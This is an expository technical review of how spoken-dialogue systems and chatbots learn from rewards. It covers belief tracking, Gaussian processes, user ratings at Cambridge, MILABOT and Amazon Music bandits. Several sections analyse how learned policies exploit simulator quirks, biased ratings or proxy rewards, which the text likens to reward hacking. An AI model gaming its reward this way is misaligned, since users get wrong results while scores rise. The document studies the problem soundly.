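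Roy and colleagues found the belief-based policy too cautious, because it kept asking questions until it was certain. Their reward probably explains much of this caution. With a penalty of 1 point for a question and 100 for a mistake, and if Flo interpreted every answer correctly, it should act without asking only when its best guess was more than 99.5% likely to be right. They suggested penalizing each further question more heavily and adjusting the reward to match users' actual satisfaction.

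A larger simulated test, which Young and colleagues reprint from earlier work on BUDS, separated the effects of belief tracking and learning. It compared three versions of a guide to an imaginary town. The first followed hand-written rules and used only the top guess, the second combined BUDS with a hand-written policy, and the third combined BUDS with a learned policy. The researchers ran 5,000 simulated dialogues at each of several error rates. At the highest rate, half the items passed to the system were wrong.

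All three versions earned about the same when errors were rare. As errors increased, the learned policy did best, but both BUDS versions did better than the first, so belief tracking was useful even without reinforcement learning.

There is also some evidence from members of the public who called for information they needed. Carnegie Mellon ran an automated bus information line for Pittsburgh outside office hours, and in 2010 it let other research groups' systems answer the calls. Carnegie Mellon's hand-written system succeeded slightly more often when speech recognition was good, which Young and colleagues attribute to its long development. Two belief-based systems did better when recognition was poor. However, the test compared whole systems, which may have differed in more than belief tracking.

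### Ten billion states

The update formula is impractical for a realistic system without approximations. Ten items with ten possible values each make 10¹⁰ combinations, and a direct calculation would take 10²⁰ steps per turn because it compares every new combination with every old one. Finding the best policy is harder still. Roy and colleagues needed 729 seconds to compute an exact policy for a cut-down, seven-state version of Flo, and their program could not finish the 13-state version. They therefore replaced the full belief with its most likely state and its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. This cut the time for the seven-state version to 0.7 seconds, but the policy earned less reward than the exact one.

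BUDS keeps a separate set of probabilities for each item, so ten items with ten values need only 100 numbers, but it loses most of the connections between items. In a simplified example from Young and colleagues, the model treats food and area as unrelated for a given type of venue, although many more restaurants are in the centre of town.

Another Cambridge system, the Hidden Information State model, instead groups complete goals and tracks the most likely groups. This preserves the connections, but the number of groups grows exponentially as the call goes on, so the system has to discard some. An early method of discarding groups could lose a probable value if its probability was spread over many of them.

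Even a compressed belief state is usually too detailed for learning a policy, so designers reduce it to 5 to 25 features, such as the highest probability for each item and whether the caller has confirmed it. The policy chooses a general action such as "confirm the food", and the system fills in the most probable food. Designers can also rule out actions that look pointless, such as greeting the caller halfway through the call. This speeds up learning but may exclude the best action.

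*Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, 2018) reports that later models trained to predict the state directly from the dialogue history, including neural networks, generally outperform trackers like BUDS.

### Gaussian processes: learning from fewer calls

Standard learning methods needed about 100,000 dialogues, more than paid callers could supply. In *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, Gašić and Young (2014) tried to reduce both the number of dialogues needed and the amount of policy design done by hand.

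A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a few noisy examples by assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs. Here the function is Q(b, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a with belief b. The designer chooses a kernel k, which specifies how closely the values of any two belief-action pairs should be related. Suppose the system has tried one pair x and received a total reward R. If the initial estimate is zero everywhere, the estimate for another pair x* becomes

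mean = R × k(x*, x) / (k(x, x) + σ²)

variance = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x)² / (k(x, x) + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the random noise in the reward.

For example, suppose the system confirms the price at a belief of 0.70 and earns 17. Let k be 100 for any pair with itself and σ² be 25. Confirming at 0.75 is very similar, so k might be 90, and the estimate becomes 12.2 with a standard deviation of 5.9. For a very different situation with k = 10, the estimate is 1.4 and the standard deviation stays near its starting value of 10, so the system has learned almost nothing about that situation from the call.

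The actual algorithm, GP-Sarsa, learns from the rewards turn by turn and combines many examples, but it generalises in the same way. Its variance also shows where its estimates are least certain, so the system can try uncertain actions there instead of choosing at random. In *Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Systems Without State Space Compression*, Gašić, Henderson and colleagues applied Gaussian processes to BUDS without first reducing the belief to a few features.

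GP-Sarsa let Su and colleagues train each policy for the Cambridge line on about 500 calls from paid callers. However, the method becomes impractical for very large tasks, so Su explored neural networks in his thesis. The noise term σ² also covers only random error, so if callers consistently overrate a certain kind of call, the Gaussian process will predict high rewards for similar calls too.

### Simulated callers and real ones

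Before these methods reduced the number of calls needed for training, most researchers trained policies on simulated callers. A simulated caller is a program that has a goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant, and answers the system's questions. It usually produces dialogue acts instead of speech, and a second program adds recognition errors. A belief-based system uses the recogniser's whole list of guesses, so the second program must imitate the wrong alternatives and confidence scores as well as the top result.

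Policies learn to exploit unrealistic behavior in the programs that simulate callers. According to Young and colleagues, a policy can very easily get excellent results on the simulator that trained it and then perform poorly with the public. This is close to reward hacking, although the reward formula may be exactly what the designer wants and the fault lies in the simulated caller. Young and colleagues recommend testing a policy on a different simulator from the one that trained it. This can expose quirks of one simulator but not a mistake that both share.

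In the confirmation example, such a mismatch can lower the score. Suppose the system interprets a simulated caller's answers correctly 95% of the time, but manages only 80% with real callers, who say things like "well, cheapish". At a belief of 0.85, a policy trained on the simulator will confirm and follow the answer, which earned 17 points in training. With real callers it earns 20 × 0.8 − 2 = 14, while recommending a restaurant at once would have earned 16.

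Fazel-Zarandi, Casale and colleagues at Amazon tried to make the errors more realistic in *Learning Robust Dialog Policies in Noisy Environments* (2017). They built a simulated user for MovieBot, an Alexa service that answers questions about films, and trained it on 966 real conversations to predict what users would ask next. The simulated user turned each request into synthetic speech, added white noise, and sent the audio through MovieBot's real speech recognition and language understanding. They adjusted the noise until the proportion of misheard words matched that of the live service.

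The policy could carry out the request, confirm it or ask for more information. It received the confidence scores and recent turns instead of a belief state. In simulation, the learned policies answered successfully about as often as a fixed policy with tuned confidence thresholds, and needed about two fewer turns per dialogue.

To check the simulator, Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues asked 31 people from the Alexa team to judge whether conversations involved a real user. They labelled 57% of the real conversations and 56% of the simulated ones as human. But people who read a finished conversation cannot judge how a real user would have reacted to a different policy. Some participants spotted simulated users because these users never became frustrated, which matters here because the policy was learning how often to ask questions. The simulated user always answered yes or no to a confirmation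 and repeated its request when asked for more information, so the only penalty for annoying it was the one the researchers had set, 3 points for a confirmation and 6 for a request to say more.

### The reward still depends on the hidden goal

A belief state helps a system act when it is unsure of the caller's goal, but it cannot show whether the designers chose the right turn penalty. It also covers only the goals the designers included. The Cambridge line has three search constraints, and none of them can represent a caller's preference for somewhere quiet.

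Calculating the reward also requires information that the belief state does not contain. The MovieBot reward adds 10 points when the system carries out the request the user intended and subtracts 12 when it carries out a different one. The researchers could apply this rule because their own program had generated the request, but they would have no record of what a real caller looking for a restaurant intended.

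Using the system's own belief as the score would hide some of its worst mistakes. Suppose the caller in the restaurant example wanted somewhere cheap, but the recogniser returned "expensive". The system asked her to confirm and misheard her "no" as "yes". Its belief in "expensive" is now 0.98, so it would receive 19.6 of the 20 points for success while sending her to the wrong restaurant.

Such errors would average out over many calls if the tracker's probabilities were accurate, but those probabilities come from models of callers and recognition errors that are only approximately right. Training on this score would favour whatever made the tracker overconfident. The designers need evidence from outside the tracker to find out whether the caller got what she wanted, and the most obvious source is the caller.

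## Learning the reward from users' ratings: the Cambridge line and MILABOT

Su and colleagues give the example of a restaurant call in which the caller never asked for the address, although the task sheet called for it. The caller rated the call a success, but the automatic check recorded a failure. The usual reward is 20 points for success minus one per turn, so this three-turn call earns 17 points by the caller's rating and −3 by the automatic check.

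Members of the public who call the system have no task sheet to check their ratings against, so designers have to rely on the ratings alone. The Cambridge researchers spent several years trying to make such ratings reliable enough to train on.

### Why callers and task checks disagree

The check counts a call as a failure whenever the caller forgets part of the task. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) report in *Learning from Real Users* that, in their experience, this happens in at least a fifth of calls from paid callers.

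Callers also make mistakes when they forget what the sheet required and don't notice that something is missing, or when they answer without much thought. Su and colleagues add that paid callers worry their answers will affect their pay.

How often callers rate calls wrongly depends on how the system behaves. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues trained a Cambridge system on 2,960 calls from 252 paid callers. The system began by choosing its actions at random. Its reward came from the callers, who pressed 1 at the end of a call if they thought they had completed the task and 0 if not. The table compares these calls with 114 calls to a policy that always chose at random and 466 calls to a policy trained with simulated callers.

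| Policy | Tasks fully completed | Calls rated successful | Completed tasks rated successful | Uncompleted tasks rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 17.7% | 36.3% | 80% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 53.8% | 76.9% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on simulated callers | 63.7% | 85.7% | 94% | 68% |

Callers rated 26% of uncompleted tasks as successful when the system acted at random and 68% when it had a trained policy, so the error is systematic. Gašić and colleagues suggest that people easily recognise failure when a system behaves irrationally, but find a sensible system harder to judge and lean towards "success". Some of the additional "success" ratings may be fair, though. A better policy answers whatever the caller asks, so more of its uncompleted tasks will be ones where the caller forgot a question. The figures don't separate the two explanations.

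Either way, ratings become less informative as the policy improves. Under random choices, a completed task was 54 percentage points more likely to get a good rating than an uncompleted one, but under the trained policy the difference was only 26 points. The policy is still rewarded for completing the task, but only about half as strongly, and it can also raise its ratings in other ways. If completion stayed at 53.8% while the share of uncompleted tasks that callers rated as successful rose from 57% to 68%, the rated success would go up by 5 points. In the live experiment, ratings and completion moved together at first and then diverged at around call 1,500.

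Gašić and colleagues also found in simulation that giving the system the wrong reward 30% of the time reduced its success much more than random errors of up to 50% in the caller's input. A system with a belief tracker can often recover from a misheard word by asking again, but nothing later in the call corrects a wrong reward.

### Keeping only the calls where both agree

One simple remedy is to train only on calls where the rating and the check agree. Gašić and colleagues tried this on 1,952 of their recorded calls, 1,362 of which met the condition. The policy trained on those 1,362 calls did better with simulated callers than the one trained on all 1,952.

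In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues then applied the filter during live training. The system learned from 1,081 of its first 1,274 calls. Callers rated 96.8% of test calls to the resulting policy as successful, compared with 93.5% for a policy trained on 10,000 simulated calls. Learning also did not fluctuate as it had in the 2011 experiment.

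The filter wastes calls, since later Cambridge experiments needed between 700 and 850 calls to collect 500 usable ones. It also requires a task sheet, so it cannot be used with members of the public, who call without one.

A less obvious problem is that the filter removes exactly the failures that callers didn't notice. In the earlier example, policy A truly succeeds in 80% of calls and policy B in 70%, but callers miss 10% of A's failures and 60% of B's. The filter therefore discards 2% of A's calls and 18% of B's. Among the calls that remain, A succeeds in 80 ÷ 98 = 82% and B in 70 ÷ 82 = 85%. B, the worse policy, still leads, though by about 4 points instead of 6. Counting the unnoticed failures as failures would restore the right order, but it would also penalise the system for every caller who forgot to ask for an address.

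### Asking callers only in doubtful cases

Su and colleagues replaced the filter with a reward model that predicts whether a call succeeded. The model learns during the same calls as the policy and doesn't need a task sheet.

The model first converts calls of different lengths into representations of the same size. After each turn, the system records 74 numbers that encode the caller's most likely intention, a summary of the belief state, the system's action and how far the call has gone. A neural network called an encoder reads the sequence of these records forwards and backwards and compresses it into 64 numbers, called an embedding. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original sequence from the embedding. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so it needs recordings of calls but no ratings. Su and colleagues used 8,565 calls from earlier trials.

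Calls with similar embeddings should have similar outcomes, but this was only partly true. In a plot of 650 test calls, failed calls of more than 15 turns mostly lay close together, while other failures were scattered among the successes.

A Gaussian process then estimates the probability of success. The Cambridge policy already used this method to estimate future reward. Here it estimates a hidden score f for each embedding d, with this kernel:

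k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

The first term is large when the embeddings are close, and l sets how quickly it falls with distance. The second term applies only to a call's relation with itself and allows for noise in the ratings, so one odd rating among many similar calls has little effect. If the estimate of f for a new call has mean μ and variance σ², the predicted probability of success is

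P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large variance pulls the prediction towards 50%. With μ = 1.2, for example, the prediction is 86% if σ² is 0.25 and 80% if σ² is 1.

The system asks for a rating only when the prediction falls between 15% and 85%. In the example, it would ask only about the call with the larger variance. The rating then sets the reward and becomes a new training example for the model. Otherwise, the system rounds the model's prediction to success or failure and gives 20 points for success and none for failure. The model has no training examples at first, so the system starts by asking about every call and narrows the range to 15–85% over the first 50 calls.

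### Four rewards compared

Su and colleagues trained the Cambridge line with four rewards, keeping the rest of the system the same. Paid callers trained three policies with each reward, and the table gives the percentage of calls they rated successful, with standard errors.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, only where the task check agrees | 85.0 ± 2.1 | not run |
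| Predictor trained on simulated calls | 89.0 ± 1.8 | not run |
| Every caller's rating | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Reward model that asks when in doubt | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

The last three systems did not differ significantly after 400 to 500 calls. The reward model's advantage over raw ratings appeared only in the longer run, where the 3.8-point difference was statistically significant. The standard errors appear to treat the roughly 1,050 calls to each system as independent, although they came from only three policies, so the result is less certain than it looks.

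The reward model used far fewer ratings. It requested 454 in 2,550 calls, or about 150 for each policy. For a public service, where callers are often unwilling to give ratings, needing fewer of them might matter more than the gain in success. But the experiment used paid callers, so it did not test whether members of the public would be more willing to give ratings if asked only occasionally.

Su and colleagues say the better result is "presumably" due to the noise term. They did not test the reward model without the noise term, so the benefit could also come from averaging over similar calls.

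The model was poor at recognising failure. Of the 2,096 calls that it scored without asking the caller, callers had rated 204 as failures. The model identified only 52% of these and gave the 20-point bonus to the other 98 or so. It almost never scored a call as a failure when the caller had rated it a success. Its overall accuracy was 95%, but a model that called everything a success would have reached 90%.

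Wrongly accepting failures did the most damage in the experiments with automatic checkers. It did not lead to a collapse here, at least within 850 calls, possibly because the policy had no easy way to produce more of the failures the model missed. The Cambridge line's narrow range of actions leaves less to exploit than free text does.

The rounding could also strengthen a bias in the ratings. If callers rate 90% of a certain kind of failed call as successful, training on raw ratings gives those calls an average of 18 points for success. Once the reward model has learned the pattern, the system no longer requests ratings for those calls and gives each one 20 points.

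Callers' ratings were also the final measure of all four systems, so a policy that left tasks incomplete without callers noticing would score well. This makes the agreement filter's low score hard to interpret. Its policies learned partly from the task check, so they might have completed more tasks and still received worse ratings. Su and colleagues suggest instead that the filter did badly because it threw away calls that callers rated as successful but that failed the task check.

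### Predicting success from simulated calls

The predictor in the second row of the table came from the 2015 experiments and needed no ratings from live callers. Su and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a call turn by turn and keeps a running summary, to predict whether a simulated caller had achieved its goal. The goal is stored in the simulator, so every training call had a correct label.

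Their argument for using the network on people relies on the simulated caller asking for everything in its goal. In simulated calls, the goal is therefore met exactly when the system provides what the caller asked for. The network isn't given the goal, so it has to predict success from the conversation alone. If it learns to recognise whether the system provided what the caller asked for, it should rate the call in which the caller forgot to ask for the address as a success.

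After training on 18,000 calls, the network classified more than 93% of new simulated calls correctly. Su and colleagues then used it as the only source of the success bonus in live training. In 600 test calls, callers rated 89.5% (± 1.7) successful, compared with 84.9% (± 2.2) for policies trained with the agreement filter. They also rated quality slightly higher, at 3.94 against 3.77 on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers conclude only that the network did at least as well as the filter, which is about as much as these margins support. The network also let the policy learn from every call.

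The network's weakness is its reliance on simulated calls. Su and colleagues later found that most failed simulated calls ran to the 30-turn limit, whereas people gave up whenever they lost patience, so their failed calls could be any length. A predictor that treats length as a sign of failure can therefore do well on simulated calls but miss the failure when a real caller hangs up after four turns. The network also takes the belief state as input, so speech that the system mishears with high confidence can mislead it.

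### Rewarding a smooth call

A call can count as a success even when the system handles it badly. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) reprint an example in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*. The caller asked for expensive European food, and the system repeated its greeting. It then asked for the price range three times, the last time after the caller had answered "european expensive". It eventually recommended a café, and the call counted as a success.

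Ultes and colleagues tried to penalise this kind of behaviour by using interaction quality as the reward. Interaction quality is an expert's rating of how well a call is going, from 1 for extremely unsatisfied to 5 for satisfied. Three experts had rated every turn of 200 calls to a bus information line, and the researchers took the median. They trained a program to predict these ratings from 16 features, such as the recogniser's confidence, the number of rejected utterances and whether the system had just repeated a question. None of the features describe what the caller wanted. For a call of T turns with a final quality of iq, the reward is

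R = 5(iq − 1) − T

The best quality therefore earns the same 20 points as success did before.

They compared the two rewards in six simulated tasks, including finding hotels and laptops, at three levels of recognition error. The quality reward produced significantly higher estimated quality in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Success was usually similar, but in all four comparisons with a significant difference, the quality reward did worse. The largest drop was for Cambridge hotels with 15% errors:

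| Measure | Trained for success | Trained for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79% | 66% |
| Estimated quality (1 to 5) | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| Turns | 7.27 | 6.53 |
| Average reward based on success | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Average reward based on quality | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Each policy scores better on the reward it was trained with. The quality estimator has no information about whether the hotel was the right one, so a policy can raise its score with shorter, smoother calls even if more of them end at the wrong hotel. The same estimator supplied the reward and measured the quality, so the higher quality score doesn't show that callers would be happier.

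Results with paid callers were more encouraging. On the restaurant task, policies trained for quality succeeded about as often as those trained for success, but they repeated themselves less and callers were slightly more satisfied. Training directly on callers' satisfaction ratings raised satisfaction a little further, but it requires asking every caller for a rating. There were only two policies for each reward, so small differences are weak evidence.

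The estimator was also less accurate than it first seemed. Its average accuracy over the five quality levels was 55%, compared with 69% for people. But Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, points out that the usual test put parts of the same call in both the training and the test data. When he kept each call entirely in one or the other, the first estimator's accuracy fell to 44%, and a new neural estimator reached 54%. Ultes argues that an error of one quality level has little effect on the reward, although one level is worth five turns in the reward formula. The new estimator was within one level 94% of the time.

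Ultes and colleagues suggest combining success and satisfaction in one reward, which would bring back the problem of choosing weights. The estimator may also work for only one kind of conversation. According to *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), the experts' rating scheme does not generalise well to conversations that move between several domains.

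### MILABOT: a chatbot with no task to complete

All these methods assume that a call either succeeds or fails. MILABOT was a chatbot for small talk, where no such outcome exists. A team at the University of Montreal built it for the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university chatbots. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the system.

*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) explains that people who asked their Alexa device for a chat were connected to one of the competing chatbots at random, without being told which. At the end, Alexa asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they would like to speak with the chatbot again. The teams wanted to raise this score.

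MILABOT had 22 response models, which proposed replies using templates, search results, facts or text from websites. Its policy chose among these replies, unless a fixed rule gave one of them priority. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the proposed replies included a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, a request to elaborate, and "bye doggie".

### What moved the scores besides the replies

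Serban and colleagues list many factors that affected users' scores but that the policy could not control. A single misunderstanding at the end could ruin the score of an otherwise good conversation. Most conversations contained several speech recognition errors. Scores probably also depended on the user's age and mood, on whether several people were taking turns, and on whether the user had expected games or quizzes.

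Ratings also varied with the topic. Under the two best policies, conversations that MILABOT opened with a question about animals, films or food scored 3.17 on average, compared with 2.91 for news and politics. The team had not expected this, because they had built several response models for news and politics. Judging from the transcripts, many users seemed to be children or teenagers. A policy that learned to talk about animals would have raised its score partly by suiting the people who happened to be using Alexa during the summer holidays.

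*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018), an analysis of the same competition, reports that users scored fewer than half of the conversations. Serban and colleagues excluded unscored conversations from training and testing. They acknowledge that this probably biased the results, because dissatisfied users were more likely to leave without giving a score.

This bias can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose half of a chatbot's users would give it 4 and half would give it 2, for an average of 3. If all the happy users rate it and only a quarter of the unhappy ones do, the recorded average is 3.6. A policy that annoyed all the unhappy users enough to make them leave without rating it would score 4.

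Designers can instead include replies that users didn't rate, but then they have to decide what a missing rating means. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users will give a language model's reply a "love" reaction. In its training data, every reply without a reaction counts as 0, whether the user disliked it or just didn't bother to react. The developers combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety.

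The scores that users did give were also unreliable. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* found that these scores did not correlate with the feedback users voiced during the conversation. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) studied 3,608 conversations about films with the chatbot that won the following year's prize. Users gave 44% of them the top score, but an expert who read 50 of these gave 27 a lower one. When experts compared pairs of conversations, their preferences contradicted the users' scores in about a third of cases. They disagreed with users 45% of the time when the scores were one point apart, which is close to chance, and 16% of the time when the scores were four points apart.

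Liang and colleagues note that many such ratings together can still show which of two chatbots is better, but they are much less useful for finding the conversations that went wrong. To clean the ratings, the researchers averaged each one with those of similar conversations, then removed ratings that seemed to mislead the model. The resulting model agreed with experts on 89.2% of pairs. Averaging over similar conversations resembles the Cambridge reward model and has the same limitation when users misjudge similar conversations in the same way. The experts are also an imperfect standard, because they read conversations that other people had enjoyed or disliked.

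*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* uses conversation length, which might seem more objective, as a substitute for ratings. MILABOT's results give little support for this. Average ratings across the six policies in its first live test were 3.1 for conversations of fewer than 10 utterances, 2.6 for those of 10 to 19, and 3.1 for those of 40 or more. Some long conversations were probably engaging, but others may have been long because frustrated users kept repeating themselves.

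### A reward model with a correlation of 0.19

Serban and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the user's final score from any point in the conversation. The model used 23 features of the conversation and the proposed reply, such as their length, the user's mood and signs of confusion. They had 4,340 scored conversations and kept a quarter for testing.

The rank correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.19, where 1 would mean that the model ordered the conversations perfectly and 0 that its order was unrelated to the real one. The model's mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for predicting the average score every time. The team blame the small amount of data and the many outside influences on the scores. A weak reward model could still be useful if its errors were random, but a policy trained on this one would learn to increase whatever the 23 features captured,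 and they explained only about 3% of the variation in scores.

The team also paid crowd workers to rate how appropriate candidate replies were, from 1 to 5, and collected 199,678 labels. This gave them far more data, with a rating for each reply instead of one for a whole conversation. However, the workers saw only the last few utterances, and they tended to overrate generic replies that become tiresome when repeated. The team corrected for this by hand, lowering every 5 to a 4 for the four response models that produced most of these replies.

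### Five ways to train the policy

The simplest learned policy chose the reply with the highest score from a model trained on the crowd labels. The team used this policy as the starting point for the other four, one of which they then adjusted to match the reward model's predictions.

Another policy learned from users' scores directly, through off-policy learning, which means training a new policy on records of what an older policy did. The method increases the probability of each recorded reply in proportion to

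w × r, where w = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h)

π(a | h) is the probability that a policy chooses reply a after conversation h. If the old policy chose a reply 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 30% of the time, w is 3, which compensates for how rarely the reply appears in the records. The reward r is the user's score divided by the number of turns, or zero if the user's next utterance was negative.

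Dividing by the number of turns gives each reply in a 20-turn conversation with a score of 4 the same reward, 0.2, as each reply in a 10-turn conversation with a score of 2. The team also trained a version that used the reward model's prediction as r.

The remaining policy learned from simulated conversations. The simulator tracked only the type of the user's last utterance, its sentiment and whether it was generic, giving 60 possible states. At each step, it picked a recorded conversation that matched the current state, and the policy chose a reply. The crowd-label model then gave a reward between −2 and 2, and another model, trained on about 500,000 recorded steps, predicted the next state. This policy could learn to choose replies for their effect on later turns, but its reward did not use users' scores.

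The team compared these policies in three A/B tests, in which the system randomly assigned each user to one version. The first test also included a hand-written rule that gave a factual answer when it could and otherwise a template reply. The table shows users' average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Policy | 29 July–6 August | 6–15 August | 15–21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | | |
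| Crowd labels | 2.80 ± 0.21 | | |
| Crowd labels, adjusted to the reward model | 2.74 ± 0.21 | | |
| Off-policy, users' scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
| Off-policy, reward model | 2.84 ± 0.23 | | |
| Simulated conversations, crowd labels | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |

In the first test, the policy trained on simulated conversations scored significantly higher than all the others. None of the other learned policies beat the hand-written rule, including the two trained on the reward model's predictions of users' scores.

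The team had tried to forecast these results from recorded conversations, using the same weights w as in off-policy training. They forecast a score of 2.45 for the policy trained directly on users' scores and 2.08 for the policy trained on simulated conversations. They warned at the time that the first policy had an unfair advantage, because its training had maximised the quantity that the forecast measured.

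The winning policy's lead disappeared in the next two tests, where the differences were not significant. Weighting the three tests by their precision gives both policies an average of about 3.0. The policy trained on simulated conversations gave riskier replies, with specific facts and news, while the one trained on users' scores tended to give safe, generic ones. Serban and colleagues suggest that, as the school holidays ended, adults may have replaced children and been less tolerant of mistakes.

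That could account for the second test, but in the third there should have been even fewer children, and the riskier policy again scored slightly higher. The team acknowledge that the tests may have been too small to distinguish the two policies. Chance seems the simplest explanation, because the first test compared six policies with about 200 ratings each, and the highest of six noisy averages is likely to overstate that policy's quality.

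## Amazon Music and Alexa skill routing: choosing between interpretations of a request

People who ask a smart speaker for a song rarely rate the result, but the speaker can record whether they keep listening. Amazon has used this kind of implicit feedback to train systems that choose between interpretations of an ambiguous request.

"Play Dark Side of the Moon" could refer to an album by Pink Floyd or a song by Lil Wayne. *Personalizing Natural Language Understanding using Multi-armed Bandits and Implicit Feedback* (Moerchen, Ernst and Zappella, 2020) describes how Amazon Music chooses between such interpretations. A language understanding model first produces a ranked list of interpretations with confidence scores. Each interpretation consists of a domain (music), an intent (play) and the named items, such as an artist and an album. The system then looks up each interpretation in the music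 catalogue.

The wording of a request is often not enough to determine the correct interpretation. "Play Let's Rock by the Black Keys" has the same form whether "Let's Rock" is a song or an album, and the model may wrongly label it a song because its training data contain more song titles. The correct interpretation can also depend on the streaming service, since "Top Country" may be a station on one and a playlist on another.

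Amazon Music originally played the top interpretation. The team found that 72% of the requests that played nothing had at least one other interpretation available, as did 45% of those that customers soon abandoned.

### Thompson sampling: when to try another interpretation

The reward is 1 if music plays for at least K seconds and 0 otherwise. Its average over all requests is the playback rate, which the team wanted to raise. They did not publish the value of K.

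The system sees the reaction only to the interpretation it plays, which makes this a contextual bandit. Past records covered only top-ranked interpretations, so a model trained on them would have had little reason to choose anything else. The team therefore used a learner that experiments on live requests. For each interpretation it receives features such as:

- the understanding model's confidence
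- how closely the catalogue entry matches the name in the request
- how often customers kept listening when the system chose this interpretation before
- how popular the request and the catalogue entry are
- how many of the words in the request the interpretation uses
- how much this customer listens to the artist
- which kinds of item it names, such as a song or a genre

The learner multiplies these features by a set of weights and adds up the results to get a score. It doesn't know the best weights, so it keeps a normal distribution over them and follows a method called Thompson sampling:

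1. Draw one set of weights at random from the distribution.
2. Score every interpretation of the request with those weights.
3. Play the interpretation with the highest score.
4. Observe the reward and update the distribution.

If a is the feature vector of an interpretation the system has played and r is the reward it earned, the updated distribution has

mean = (σ²V + λI)⁻¹ b

covariance = (σ²V + λI)⁻¹

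where V = Σ aaᵀ and b = Σ ra, summed over everything played so far. I is the identity matrix, and σ² and λ are constants that control how wide the distribution starts and how fast it narrows.

In the simplest case, each interpretation has one feature of its own, equal to 1, and both constants are 1. After n plays and s successes, the estimated reward is s/(n + 1) and its variance is 1/(n + 1). Suppose the system has played an album 99 times with 60 successes, and a song of the same name 3 times with 2 successes. The album's estimate is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the song's is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.50. The song's random draw is higher than the album's about 42% of the time, so the system keeps trying the song. If the song reaches 99 plays with only 40 successes, that chance falls to about 8%.

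Amazon's version uses the same weights for all requests, so what it learns from one title affects its choices for others. It updates the weights every few minutes. After about ten hours of live learning, more than 95% of its decisions matched those it would have made with earlier weights.

### What the playback reward misreads

Some customers hear the right song but change their minds within K seconds, which counts as a failure. Others let the wrong song play because they are curious or distracted, which counts as a success. Moerchen and colleagues accept both errors, arguing that learning methods can tolerate a small amount of noise.

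Some evidence suggests that such errors are uncommon. In *Leveraging User Engagement Signals For Entity Labeling in a Virtual Assistant*, Muralidharan, Kao and colleagues (2019) describe a similar signal at Apple, which counts a song as a success once it has played for 30 seconds. They chose this threshold by comparing listening times with human grades, and the graders approved the vast majority of songs that played for longer. They also found that most people who switched to a related song had received the wrong one.

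A low average error rate is not enough, though, if customers tolerate some wrong answers more than others. Suppose 55% of the people who ask for a title want an obscure song and 45% want a famous album, and everyone who gets the right one keeps listening. Of the people who wanted the album, 10% let the song play anyway, and of the people who wanted the song, 40% let the album play. The song then has a playback rate of 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 59.5%, and the album has a rate of 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 67%. The bandit will learn to play the album, although most people wanted the song.

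Even an accurate feedback signal favours the interpretation that most users intend. In Apple's example, "Play one by Metallica" could mean any Metallica song or the song called "One". Most people who say this listen to "One", so Apple's model learns that reading, and Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that it may play "One" for someone who wanted any Metallica song. Amazon's feature for how much a customer likes an artist can help when the readings name different artists, as when a Lil Wayne fan asks for "Dark Side of the Moon", but it can't distinguish between readings that name the same artist.

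### Rules, bandit and errors

Before building the bandit, the Amazon team tried a simple rule. If the top interpretation had not led to playback in the past, the system went down the list until it found one that had. For "ballerina", the top interpretation was a genre, and the rule replaced it with a rock song that had "ballerina" in its title. The playback rate for this request rose from zero to a very low level, which was an improvement if judged only by the reward.

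The team added a guardrail that stopped the system from replacing a genre with a song. Such guardrails prevented many bad results but also blocked some good corrections. In an A/B test, the rules raised the playback rate by 0.18 percentage points.

The bandit replaced the rules in November 2018 and added a further 0.37 points in the United States and 0.41 in Britain. The US gain was the largest from any single Amazon Music project that year. Gains from later versions ranged from 0.15 points in France to 0.93 in Japan.

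These gains look small partly because the bandit rarely intervened. It could overrule the top interpretation only if that interpretation's playback rate appeared to be below 25% and the alternative's was above 25% or unknown. In a simulation on requests with several interpretations, this happened 3.8% of the time. If the live system behaved similarly, a gain of 0.37 points over all requests would mean the playback rate rose by roughly 10 points or more on the requests the bandit changed. For "play china", where the bandit chose a song called "China" over an artist, the playback rate rose by 71 points.

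The 25% limit also means that the bandit may never act on the request "Dark Side of the Moon". If enough people want the Pink Floyd album, its playback rate stays above the limit and the system keeps playing it for everyone who makes the request. Moerchen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for requests where a popular result competes with a niche one.

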